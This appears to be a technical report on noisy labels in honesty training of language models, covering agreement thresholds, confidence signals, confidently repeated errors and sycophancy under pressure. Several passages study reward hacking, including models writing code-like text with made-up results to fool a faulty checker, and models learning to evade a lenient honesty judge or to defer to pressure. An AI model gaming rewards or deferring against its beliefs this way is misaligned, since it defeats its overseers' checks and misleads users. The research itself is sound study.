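With single-draw honesty labels, a wrong label on a yes/no question reverses the reward for every response to that question. The average update is still the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2e, since the correct update has weight 1 − e and its reverse has weight e. But there are fewer independent errors to cancel out than if each response's reward were flipped separately. Wrong labels do less damage on mathematics questions with open answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites one in which only 37% of majority labels were correct at the start of training but 92% of rewards were, because few wrong answers matched a wrong majority.

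The error rate for a single draw, 1 − p, also differs between questions, so each question's update is multiplied by its own 2p − 1, the same factor as in the reward calculation above. For the earlier mixture of 70% S-like and 30% L-like questions, three-quarters of the update remains on average, and about five-sixths of that comes from the stable questions. If answers are more stable on some subjects than others, such as capital cities compared with treaty dates, this uneven scaling changes what the model learns as well as how fast it learns.

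The formula doesn't apply directly to supervised fine-tuning, which has no step that subtracts the average. Independent errors still average out across a batch, but when each target is a single draw, the model settles at p instead of moving more slowly towards 100%.

How much noise training can tolerate depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that deliberately reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. A Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where 1 − 2e is zero, it learned nothing. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%, although the theory predicts only slower learning. A fixed training budget or a penalty for moving away from the original model can also turn slower learning into a lasting loss of performance.

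Training on a model's own wrong answers lowers its accuracy more as the share of wrong answers grows. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reused a dataset of supposedly wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter model and found that at least 16% were right. After removing these, they trained the same model on mixtures of correct and wrong answers. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and by 9.8 points with only wrong labels. Earlier claims that such training hardly needs correct labels therefore relied partly on data that still contained them. However, some of the mathematically wrong answers would be the right targets for honesty training, because the model believed them.

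### Shared errors in honesty data

A constant preference for option A, or for "false", is an error shared across questions. If a model answers "false" whenever it is uncertain, hundreds of unrelated questions get the same label. Their gradients add up, and the model can learn a general rule of answering "false" when uncertain. Larger batches reduce random noise in the update but don't remove this bias.

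A trainer who shuffles the answer options to remove letter bias should shuffle them again between the neutral question and the pressured prompt. Suppose a model picks D whenever it doesn't know the answer. Shuffling before the neutral question makes the content of the label random, but if the pressured prompt keeps the same order, the target is still the letter D. If the trainer reshuffles the options for the pressured prompt and converts the target to its new letter, the labels on unknown questions fall on all four letters about equally often, and the errors become mostly independent instead of shared. For yes/no questions, the trainer could reverse the statement in half the pressured prompts and convert the target, although negations cause other mistakes.

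Counting the labels is an easy check. If the trainer has shuffled the options, each letter should be the neutral answer about equally often, whatever the model believes, so an excess of D shows a shared preference for that letter.

Other shared errors can come from the program that reads the answers or from a question template used throughout the dataset. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail on widely shared misconceptions because the mathematical or factual errors would align. But if a model really believes the misconception, the honesty label is correct.

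Shared errors are especially dangerous when a model can earn rewards by producing them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to do arithmetic and added faults to the program that checked their answers. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a reliable checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly sound working, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes.

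Many of the reassuring results on noisy rewards leave out such faults. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for example, flipped the results of programming tests at random, and states that its controlled experiments did not model persistent blind spots. An honesty reward could easily have a blind spot. MASK never counts a vague reply as a lie, because the judge can't extract a value from it. If a trainer rewarded a model simply for not lying by that standard, evasion would be rewarded on every question, and the model could learn to evade much faster than to be honest.

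### Labels from another model

The source of the labels can matter more than their quality. Africa and Mani tested this on reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Their main experiments found that consistency training reduces some kinds of misbehaviour and strengthens others. For the reward hacking test, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B to hack its rewards, then fine-tuned it on labels that five consistency methods had produced from its own answers. In some runs, they replaced a quarter or half of those labels with another model's answers.

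The appendix gives these average changes in the rate of reward hacking, where a larger fall means stronger suppression.

| Labels replaced | From an 8B model | From the 70B instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| None | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

Labels from the stronger 70-billion-parameter model almost eliminated the benefit, while labels from the smaller one increased it. Africa and Mani suggest that the larger model's answers may have differed too much from those of the model being trained, but they did not test this explanation separately.

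The smaller source was the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B according to the main text, but the base version (before instruction training) according to the appendix. The two versions may answer quite differently, so we can't tell from the improvement which kind of label helps. The two runs with no replacements should have been equivalent, but their results differ by 5.4 points. That gap is too small to explain the contrast at 50%, though the table gives no margins of error.

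The units are also doubtful. The appendix gives the initial rate of reward hacking as 22.78%, so it can't have fallen by 39 percentage points. If the changes are relative, the rate fell to about 14% when the 8B model supplied half the labels and stayed near 22% when the 70B model did. A worked example in the same appendix gives an initial rate of about 76% for this kind of model, so the 22.78% figure may be wrong.

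The experiment tested the effect of where labels come from, not the effect of their instability. Even if the 70B model answered every prompt very consistently, its labels could have carried a style or approach that was hard for the smaller model to learn. Irpan and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained Gemini on old GPT-3.5 Turbo responses. To isolate the effect of instability, a trainer would have to take every label from the same model and vary only how often its neutral answers agree.

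## How much agreement should a target require?

A trainer can filter out noisy labels by asking each neutral question several times and keeping it only if the answers agree. MASK's "no belief" rule does this with three repeats. A stricter rule lets fewer unsettled answers through, but it also discards more questions that the model nearly always answers the same way.

### Requiring identical answers

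If a model says "yes" with probability p, the probability that n answers all agree is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

With three repeats, S passes 86% of the time, L 37% and U 26%. When an item passes, its label is the modal answer over 99% of the time for S, 93% for L and 65% for U. The rule cuts the error rate from 30% with single samples to 7% on L, but only from 45% to 35% on U.

Suppose the model's answers to 30% of the items in a dataset are coin flips and the rest of the items resemble S. A coin-flip item gets three identical answers a quarter of the time, so these items make up about 11% of those that pass. Requiring five identical answers reduces that to about 3%, but raises the share of good items lost from 14% to 23%.

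A trainer can do better on both counts by taking more samples and allowing a little disagreement. The table shows how often each kind of question passes.

| Rule | S | L | U | Coin flip | W, first wording only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 agree | 86% | 37% | 26% | 25% | 73% |
| 5 of 5 agree | 77% | 17% | 7% | 6% | 59% |
| At least 8 of 10 agree | 99% | 38% | 13% | 11% | 93% |
| At least 9 of 10 agree | 91% | 15% | 3% | 2% | 74% |

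Requiring at least nine of ten answers to agree keeps more of S than requiring three identical answers, and coin flips make up only 1% of what passes in the mixed dataset. It takes more samples, but the trainer can stop early once each answer has appeared twice, because nine of the ten can then no longer agree. About 78% of coin flips would drop out within six samples.

None of these rules filters out W, because the model answers its first wording fairly consistently. If all six answers must match, W passes 53% of the time when the first wording is asked six times, but less than 1% of the time when each wording is asked three times. S passes 74% of the time either way, so splitting the samples between wordings doesn't lower the pass rate for questions where the wording doesn't matter.

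How much agreement to require depends on the kind of errors that remain. Independent errors mostly slow reinforcement learning down, so a trainer with little data might accept a looser rule. Errors from a shared habit do more damage, and a threshold doesn't remove them. For example, if a model always says "no" to questions it can't answer, those answers agree every time. If such questions made up 30% of a dataset and the rest resembled S, they would make up 33% of the questions left after requiring agreement across three repeats.

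### Other signals of confidence

Vote share, the proportion of samples that give the most common answer, is only one of the signals a threshold can use.

| Signal | What the trainer measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Share of samples with the most common answer | A close second answer; the effect of the wording |
| Entropy | Spread of the samples over all answers | A near tie between two answers |
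| Gap | Lead of the top answer over the second | How widely the remaining answers scatter |
| Token probability | Probability of the words in one reply | Other ways of phrasing the same answer |
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate that its answer is right | A habit of stating high figures |
| Agreement across wordings | Share of wordings that lead to the same answer | Any error that all the wordings produce |

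Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared the first three. On a yes/no question, all three carry the same information, since a 70% vote share always means a gap of 40 points. They differ when there are more possible answers. The paper gives an example with ten options and two cases, both with a vote share of 50%. In one case, the second most common answer gets 49% of the samples. In the other, the remaining nine answers split the other half equally.

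Entropy and the gap rank the two cases in opposite orders. The entropy score, rescaled so that 1 means full consistency, is 0.67 for the near tie and 0.22 for the scattered answers. The gap is 1 point for the near tie and 44 for the scattered answers. The gap is the better guide for choosing an honesty label, because a few more samples could easily reverse the label in the near tie, whereas the scattered case has a clear leading answer. Even in the scattered case, though, the model gives some other answer half the time.

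Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each signal predicts whether an answer is correct. They drew 40 samples at temperature 0.4 on nine sets of reasoning questions and measured each signal by its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25. For GPT-4, the three sampling signals scored between 0.114 and 0.119, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.154 in words and 0.181 as a percentage. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, stated confidence scored about 0.27, worse than the constant guess. Three to five samples were enough for a noticeable improvement.

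Token probability did much worse than the sampling signals on the eight open models, scoring above 0.25 on all of them. Lyu and colleagues averaged it over every token in the reply, so it partly reflected how predictable the phrasing was. Token probability works better for one-word answers without reasoning, where the probability of "yes" gives the answer distribution for that wording without any sampling. If the model reasons first, the probability of its final word leaves out the variation that different reasoning would have caused.

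These scores measure accuracy and come from old models. To train for honesty, a trainer needs to know what the model generally answers, and vote share is a direct estimate of this. Stated confidence is also more trustworthy in strong 2026 models, because Smolin and Wilder found that it predicts such models' decisions well.

Agreement across wordings is the only signal in the table that would expose W. It can also produce false alarms, because adding a double negative to a question can change the model's answer even when that answer is otherwise stable. Trainers should therefore start with plain paraphrases.

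### Abstaining when the vote is divided

Most experiments with agreement thresholds reward a model for matching its own majority answer to each mathematics problem. Researchers score the model against the correct answers, so the results measure accuracy, but the methods for handling a divided vote could also apply to honesty labels.

In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) draw 32 or 64 samples and use the top answer as a positive label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the second by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, they assign no positive label.

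The rule matters because of how their training method scales rewards. Group relative policy optimisation compares each response with the others to the same question. If a share f of the responses match the label, each of them gets a push of

√((1 − f)/f).

If a fraction f of the sampled responses match the label, each matching response gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f). That weight is 3 when 10% match and one third when 90% match. Averaged over all the responses, the push toward the label is √(f(1 − f)), which is 0.3 in both cases. Without an agreement threshold, a label with 10% of the votes therefore moves the model as much as one with 90%.

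The method also gives a negative label to any answer that gets less than 12.5% of the votes, but only if the model was at least as uncertain as usual while writing it, judged by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. The second condition protects rare answers that the model reached confidently.

With 32 samples per question, the small model Qwen2.5-3B averaged 34.7% over five exams, compared with 33.1% when trained with plain majority voting. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 49.3%, compared with 41.6% for plain voting. Most of this larger gain comes from one exam, Minerva, on which training with plain voting broke down. The average gain on the other four exams was about 2.8 points.

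Yan and colleagues then removed one part at a time. Without the thresholds for positive labels, the 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 8.4% to 3.9% on a hard contest but rose from 41.5% to 41.8% on an easier one. Removing the negative labels instead lowered the scores more, to 1.2% and 37.7%. Abstaining seems to help mainly when the votes are widely scattered, and it helps less than the negative labels do. The hard contest has only 30 problems, so these differences are uncertain.

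Requiring a larger lead produced the same trade-off for the 7-billion-parameter model. Raising the required lead from zero to 12.5 points improved the model's score on the hard contest from 18.8% to 22.8%. Raising it to 25 points left that score almost unchanged but lowered the score on the easier contest from 68.5% to 65.6%. The paper also lists an easier-contest score of 67.5% for what appears to be the same 12.5-point setting, so one-point differences mean little.

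The 3-billion-parameter model scored 29.5% on Minerva with strict thresholds, compared with 31.6% with plain voting. Minerva includes physics problems whose answers can take several equivalent forms. Yan and colleagues think these forms split the votes for the correct answer, so the votes fell short of the threshold too often and the model received few positive labels. The same could happen to honesty labels if the program counts "Queens" and "Queens, New York" as different answers. A trainer should merge equivalent answers before applying any threshold.

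Numerical thresholds that are strict for open answers can be very lenient for yes/no questions. The top yes/no answer always has at least half the votes, so the 37.5% condition has no effect. To meet the required lead, it needs at least 19 of 32 votes, which happens 38% of the time with coin flips and 45% of the time with U.

### Weighting labels and questions by agreement

A threshold treats an item just above it as fully reliable and an item just below it as worthless. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, use gradual weights instead. For each problem, they sample 16 responses and treat every distinct answer as a possible label. If answer j has a share f_j of the samples, its weight is

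w_j = g(f_j) / Σ g(f_l),

where the sum runs over all the answers and g is a bell-shaped curve that gives more weight to common answers. The curve's width, σ, determines how much weight rare answers keep. If no answer gets at least three of the 16 votes, the method penalises every response to that problem. A second weight makes the whole update smaller for problems on which a frozen copy of the original model disagreed with itself.

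Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks. Its average score was 38.0% before training, 42.2% with plain majority voting, 51.0% with RESTRAIN and 51.4% with the correct answers as labels. RESTRAIN came so close to the correct labels largely because it beat them by 7 points on one science benchmark. Without that benchmark, the averages are 38.7% for majority voting, 44.9% for RESTRAIN and 46.9% for correct labels. RESTRAIN's gain is still large for a method that uses no answer key.

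But the method is very sensitive to its settings. The table shows the average across six benchmarks when Yu and colleagues changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Lower value | Chosen value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width σ of the weighting curve | 42.2% (0.25) | 51.0% (0.5) | 37.0% (1) |
| Votes needed to avoid the penalty | 42.5% (2) | 51.0% (3) | 43.0% (5) |
| Size of the penalty | 44.0% (0.1) | 51.0% (1) | 39.1% (2) |

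Each neighbouring value loses at least 7 points, and some remove the entire gain. These comparisons use the benchmarks' answer keys. A trainer without one, as in honesty training, would have trouble finding the narrow range that works.

With the penalty set to zero, the method ignores problems on which no answer gets three votes. It scored 41.7% this way, about the same as when those problems stayed in without a penalty (42.1%), so dropping the most divided problems did not help in this case. The penalty would never apply to a yes/no question, since one answer always has at least eight of the 16 votes.

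A threshold for honesty labels should be applied to agreement among the original model's answers, measured before training. Training on common answers makes a model's answers agree more often, so later measurements partly reflect the training. Yu and colleagues calculated the weight for each problem once, before training. When they kept updating these problem weights instead, training collapsed after about 100 steps.

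Wang and colleagues, who separated sampling error from wrong majorities, also adjust training according to the vote. They sample 32 responses, choose one answer as the label, and form eight pairs, each with one response that gives that answer and one that doesn't. They then train the model with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that makes the first response in each pair more probable relative to the second.

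They add weights to the pairs within each question. Let ν be the probability that the current model puts a pair in the intended order, relative to a reference copy. The pair's weight is proportional to ν^(1/β), where β is twice the vote share of the most common answer. When the vote is divided, β is small, which shifts weight towards pairs the model already orders correctly. Those pairs need little further change, so the model changes less in response to that question.

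On yes/no questions the effect would be mild. For two pairs with ν of 0.8 and 0.4, the factor that limits the update's size, the weighted average of 1 − ν, is 0.37 when the vote is nearly unanimous and 0.33 when it is evenly split. Also, the reference copy is the model from the previous round, so every pair starts a round at 0.5 with equal weight, and the adjustment has an effect only as the model changes within that round.

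Wang and colleagues report that their method matched or beat every other method they tested in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Of those 24, it was the outright best in 18 and tied in four, and every method collapsed in the other two. With a fixed β, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% instead of 45.8% on an 83-problem contest and 72.3% instead of 73.3% on a set of 500 problems, so adjusting β to the vote seems to help somewhat.

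Part of the full method would be unsuitable for training honesty. After the first round, the method chooses the label by how much recent training has raised the probability of each response, not by counting votes, so the label could differ from what the original model usually says. Another part stores the responses once all 32 agree, and trains on them again if the majority later changes. This keeps the model from forgetting a steady answer, whether or not the answer is right.

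### Answers that are steady and wrong

All these methods treat agreement as a sign of a good label, but a model can repeat a mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied wrong answers that kept the same meaning across 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and one greedy answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but consistent errors did not, and sometimes became slightly more common.

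Tan and colleagues then tested whether various signals could separate these errors from correct answers. Each score below is the probability that a signal ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, so 0.5 is chance. Each range covers four models and two question sets.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over meanings | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
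| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors because the researchers had selected errors with almost no entropy. The probe did best, but it needs training examples with known answers, and its score fell when the researchers trained it on one question set and tested it on the other.

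Another model can often help find errors that a model repeats consistently. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time, and adding a second model's activations improved detection. Using a second model this way would be a mistake in honesty training, because Llama's disagreement is evidence that Qwen is wrong but doesn't show that Qwen believes something else.

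*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines confident error more broadly, counting a wrong answer as a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in correct answers. When confidence was measured by vote share on a set of trivia questions, delusions made up 20.1% of the errors of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 53.2% of those of a newer 70-billion-parameter one. For Qwen2.5, the share rose from 32.1% at 7 billion parameters to 41.9% at 72 billion, but on a second question set it fell from 31.5% to 21.7%.

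Combining signals helped, but vote share alone gave most of the improvement. For the largest Qwen model, 71.9% of trivia errors were delusions when judged by the model's verdict on its own answers, 41.9% when judged by vote share, and 33.5% when judged by both combined.

Delusions were also hard to remove. Xu and colleagues trained models to answer "I don't know" in place of their wrong answers, but the models still gave that answer less often for delusions than for other errors. When asked to reconsider, they also kept their original answer more often if it was a delusion.

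False answers that a model gives consistently are a serious problem when it trains on its own majority answers to become more accurate, because no agreement threshold will exclude them. When the goal is honesty, most of them are good labels, because a model that repeats a false answer, is confident in it and stands by it when challenged behaves as though it believes the answer. The label is wrong only if the consistent answer doesn't express a belief.

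### Testing an answer against related facts

*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2026) argues that models hold many of their perfectly repeated answers only weakly. The researchers collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they showed the model a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

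This result has three possible explanations. The model may never have had a firm belief, in which case the 30 identical answers were misleading. It may have kept its belief but gone along with the group, which is the behaviour honesty training is meant to correct. Or it may have taken the other agents' answers as evidence and changed its mind. Accuracy under pressure can't distinguish these cases, so a trainer shouldn't discard a label just because the model abandons it when others disagree. The size of the fall also depends on the set-up. In later tests of the same model, also with unanimous wrong answers, accuracy was 62% on the weaker group of facts and 81% on the stronger one.

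The researchers' measure of strength, neighbour-consistency belief, uses questions about related facts. For each of 2,000 questions, a language model wrote three kinds of neighbour:

- a yes/no question about an attribute of the correct answer, such as where a city is;
- a yes/no question about something that must be true if the answer is correct;
- a multiple-choice question that separates the correct answer from similar ones.

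Automatic checks removed unclear or incorrect questions, and a neighbour stayed in only if at least two of three human experts approved it. Each main question ended up with about eight neighbours. The team sampled 30 answers to the main question and 10 to each neighbour at temperature 0.7. The score is

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m)^(1/m),

where p₀ is the share of correct answers to the main question, p₁ to p_m are the shares for its m neighbours, and the exponent stops questions with many neighbours from getting lower scores automatically.

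Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly and gets four neighbours right 100%, 100%, 90% and 10% of the time. The score is 0.55, although the neighbours' ordinary average is 0.75. If the model always got one neighbour wrong, the score would be zero.

In one of the paper's examples, a model said in every sample that a railway in Waldo County, Maine, started in the city of Belfast. When asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no. After reading a text that placed another stop, Burnham Junction, in the county, it named that stop as the starting point instead. Its original answer was stable but didn't fit with its answer about Belfast's location.

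To test the measure, Xu and colleagues took questions that each model had answered perfectly in isolation and compared the 35% with the highest neighbour scores to the 35% with the lowest. The table shows how far accuracy fell when the model read misleading messages from other agents. Some messages gave a wrong answer, while others stated true but irrelevant facts about that answer.

| Model | High neighbour score | Low neighbour score |
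|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

The score clearly adds information that 30 identical answers didn't provide. But even the high-scoring groups lost 11 to 19%, so a high score doesn't mean an answer is safe from pressure. Part of the difference may come from familiarity. On a ten-point scale, another language model rated the high-scoring facts at about 7 for popularity and the low-scoring ones at about 4, and the high-scoring facts were also easier. A strict threshold on this score would therefore favour well-known facts.

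Some neighbour questions are ambiguous as well. One asks whether "Emma" is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii without identifying her as Queen Emma, so a "no" is weak evidence about what the model believes.

The measure would need to change for honesty training, because its neighbours start from the correct answer and its score counts correct replies, so a coherent false belief would score badly. A trainer could instead build the neighbours from the model's own answer. For example, if the model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it should also say that the federal parliament meets there. MASK's two indirect questions already work roughly like this. Two may be enough to be useful, because the high-scoring group stayed more resistant even when Xu and colleagues calculated the score from only a fifth of the neighbours.

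### Training an answer to hold in different contexts

Xu and colleagues also tried to make weak answers stronger, with a method they call structure-aware training. They started with 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B mostly got wrong, scoring 4.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 paraphrased questions and answers, with three passes over the data, raised that to 92.4%. The next stage used two copies of the resulting model:

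1. A frozen copy, the teacher, reads the question alone and supplies a probability for each possible output.
2. The other copy, the student, reads the same question after an added passage. Some passages contain information related to the fact, and others are ordinary web text.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

For an added passage c, the loss is

Σ P_T(y | x) log [P_T(y | x) / P_S(y | c, x)],

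where x is the question, the sum runs over possible outputs y, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. It is zero when the passage makes no difference to the answer. The student made one pass over 30,000 examples.

This is a form of consistency training, and it closely resembles the method of Han and colleagues, in which a frozen copy also sees only the neutral prompt. The passages added here contain no pressure, but the training still improved resistance to pressure. The table shows accuracy on the 100 facts. The middle column of figures is for a model that learned the facts from questions with supporting evidence.

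| Test | Paraphrased answers only | With supporting evidence | Structure-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 92.4% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| Misleading messages from other agents | 20.1% | 31.0% | 58.1% |
| Misleading text attributed to a source | 41.6% | 35.7% | 63.0% |

The student's average accuracy under the two kinds of pressure was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better alternative. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the student started from the model already trained on paraphrased answers, so it saw about twice as many training examples in total. A fairer test would have continued ordinary fine-tuning for just as long.

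The results for paraphrased answers alone also show that a steady answer to the plain question can be easy to overturn. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave the right answer more than nine times in ten, but it kept that answer after messages from other agents only one time in five. The second stage made the same answers much more resistant without adding any evidence that they were true. The loss does not check whether the teacher's answer is correct, and Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to protect false information from correction.

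## What is lost when low-agreement items are dropped?

Dropping the questions on which a model's neutral answers disagree makes the labels cleaner, but leaves mostly easy questions about well-known subjects. If the model also changes its unsettled answers more easily under pressure, dropping these questions removes the examples it most needs to train on.

Suppose again that 70% of the questions in a dataset resemble S and 30% resemble L. If the trainer keeps only questions where at least nine of ten answers agree, the share resembling L falls to about 7%.

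A filter that keeps only questions with unanimous answers can remove far more questions for some subjects and models than for others. When Guo and colleagues sampled GPT-5.4's answers repeatedly, the samples disagreed on about 10% of economics questions but nearly half of business questions. On some question sets, Gemma 3 27B gave mixed answers to only about 4% of questions, while Olmo 3.1 32B did so on up to 75%.

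### Do unsettled answers give way more easily?

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) treats a change of answer as crossing a threshold. The model's neutral margin is log P(a) − log P(b), where a is the correct answer and b a false one. Pressure towards b reduces the margin, and the answer changes when the reduction exceeds the neutral margin. The same arithmetic works if a is the answer the model believes, whether or not it is correct.

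If a share p of the answers to a yes/no question are "yes", the margin is log(p/(1 − p)). The margin is 2.9 for S, 0.8 for L and 0.2 for U. The table shows what the share of "yes" answers would be if pressure reduced every margin by the same amount.

| Question | No pressure | Margin reduced by 1 | Margin reduced by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 95% | 87% | 26% |
| L | 70% | 46% | 4% |
| U | 55% | 31% | 2% |

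The weaker pressure reverses the usual answer on L and U but not on S. The stronger pressure reverses all three, and S loses the most, 69 points against 53 for U. A filter therefore removes the most vulnerable questions only if the pressure is fairly mild. Real pressure varies widely in strength. Across 56 open models, De Marez and colleagues found that 17% of correct answers were overturned when a user was very unsure of a false answer, 47% when the user was very sure, and 55% when the user appealed to an expert.

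Direct measurements mostly agree with this account. The table shows how often models accepted a user's wrong suggestion in the tests by Guo and colleagues, averaged over seven models.

| Question set | All samples agreed | Some samples disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

The rate was higher on the unsettled questions in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, although the difference was tiny in a few. The exception was Olmo on business questions, where the rate was 4.6% on unsettled questions and 4.9% on settled ones. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B on economics, the figures imply that only about 4% of the questions were unsettled, but these produced nearly a third of all the switches.

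The other two-thirds came from questions on which the model had always given the same answer, so a filtered dataset would still contain plenty of cases in which pressure changes the model's answer. Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern on moral questions. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer by 91.7 percentage points on the ten questions where its samples were most mixed, and by 17.5 points on questions where all 21 samples agreed. But there were so many unanimous questions that they accounted for about half the total effect in the three models most affected by such opinions.

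Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, found a smaller difference under stronger pressure. They gave six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters a text that repeated the same wrong answer six times without attribution. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers overall, and 77.3% of those to which they had first given a probability below 90%. When only asked to double-check, they abandoned 10.3% of their correct answers. This fits the table above, in which strong pressure overturns settled answers too. However, Hu and Qu measured confidence from the token probabilities for a single prompt, which would miss the instability of a question like W.

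Unstable answers may not directly cause the higher rates of sycophancy. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that models tend to keep an answer when they can check the user's claim, and to defer when checking is difficult. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found more sycophancy on questions that the model had originally answered wrongly. Hard questions probably cause both unstable answers and deference. Either way, an agreement filter removes many of the hard questions from training.

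### Are partly known facts useful in training?

Showing that unsettled answers are vulnerable doesn't show that training on them helps. The best-known experiment on this is a few years old and concerns accuracy. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted factual questions by how reliably Google's PaLM 2-S, then a mid-sized model, could answer them. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples. They took one greedy answer and 16 answers at temperature 0.5 from each prompt, 170 answers in all, and used four categories:

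- Highly known: all ten greedy answers were correct (24% of questions).
- Maybe known: some greedy answers were correct (23%).
- Weakly known: no greedy answer was correct, but at least one of the other samples was (17%).
- Unknown: no answer was correct (36%).

They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions from each category, always with the correct answer as the label, and tested it on different questions. The table's first three result columns come from stopping training when performance on a separate development set was best. The last column comes from training for 50 passes over the data.

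| Training questions | All test questions | Highly known | Maybe known | All, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 98.7% | 60.1% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 98.4% | 69.9% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 95.0% | 59.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 95.6% | 52.9% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 98.0% | 67.6% | 41.8% |

A model trained only on the best-known facts scored about 10 points lower on partly known facts than one trained on partly known facts, and did almost no better elsewhere. Training on the natural mixture worked nearly as well as training on partly known facts alone, so a trainer may need to keep only some of the partly known facts. Training on unknown facts did little harm with early stopping but a lot after many passes. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) recreates this setting with the same categories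 and interprets the harm as the model forgetting facts it already knew.

By analogy, an honesty trainer who keeps only high-agreement questions might teach the model to stand by its firmest beliefs but not its weaker ones. The analogy is limited because Gekhman and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not whether they agreed with each other. If a model always says Sydney is the capital of Australia, its answers agree perfectly, but by their measure the true capital would count as unknown to the model. An agreement filter would rightly keep this question, since honesty training aims to match the model's answers to its own beliefs.

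The labels used in honesty training can also differ from those Gekhman and colleagues used. One of their partly known questions asks for the capital of Toledo District in Belize. The model sometimes gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan, the national capital, but they always trained it on Punta Gorda. An honesty trainer has no answer key and might record Belmopan. Without the correct labels, including such questions could stop being beneficial.

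Other results on accuracy suggest that hard questions are worth keeping when the trainer can label them correctly, but that keeping them is riskier when the labels come from the models themselves. *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025) reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model only on questions that a smaller model had answered wrongly improved accuracy by 2.15% on average over training on the full set. Selecting those questions required correct answers. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models trained on their own solutions to sums and mazes. Keeping only the solutions on which several models agreed improved both the data and the results.

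*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a filter that is nearly the reverse of an agreement filter. The filter discards problems on which every sampled answer agrees with the proposed one, because a model that already solves a problem reliably has little left to learn from it. Honesty training shouldn't use this rule, because a model can answer a neutral question the same way every time and still change its answer under pressure, which is what the training is meant to correct. The difference between neutral and pressured answers is a better guide to which questions are useful, provided it is measured with enough samples to separate it from noise.

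### Missing beliefs in honesty scores

Items with no settled belief also complicate evaluation, because MASK's main score counts them as not lying. The table shows results from Ren and colleagues (2025) and adds a column for lies as a share of the items on which the model either lied or was explicitly honest.

| Model | Lied | Explicitly honest | Lies as a share of the two | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
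| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 49% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% | 18.8% | 56% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.5% | 27.1% | 62% | 73.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 36% | 82.2% |

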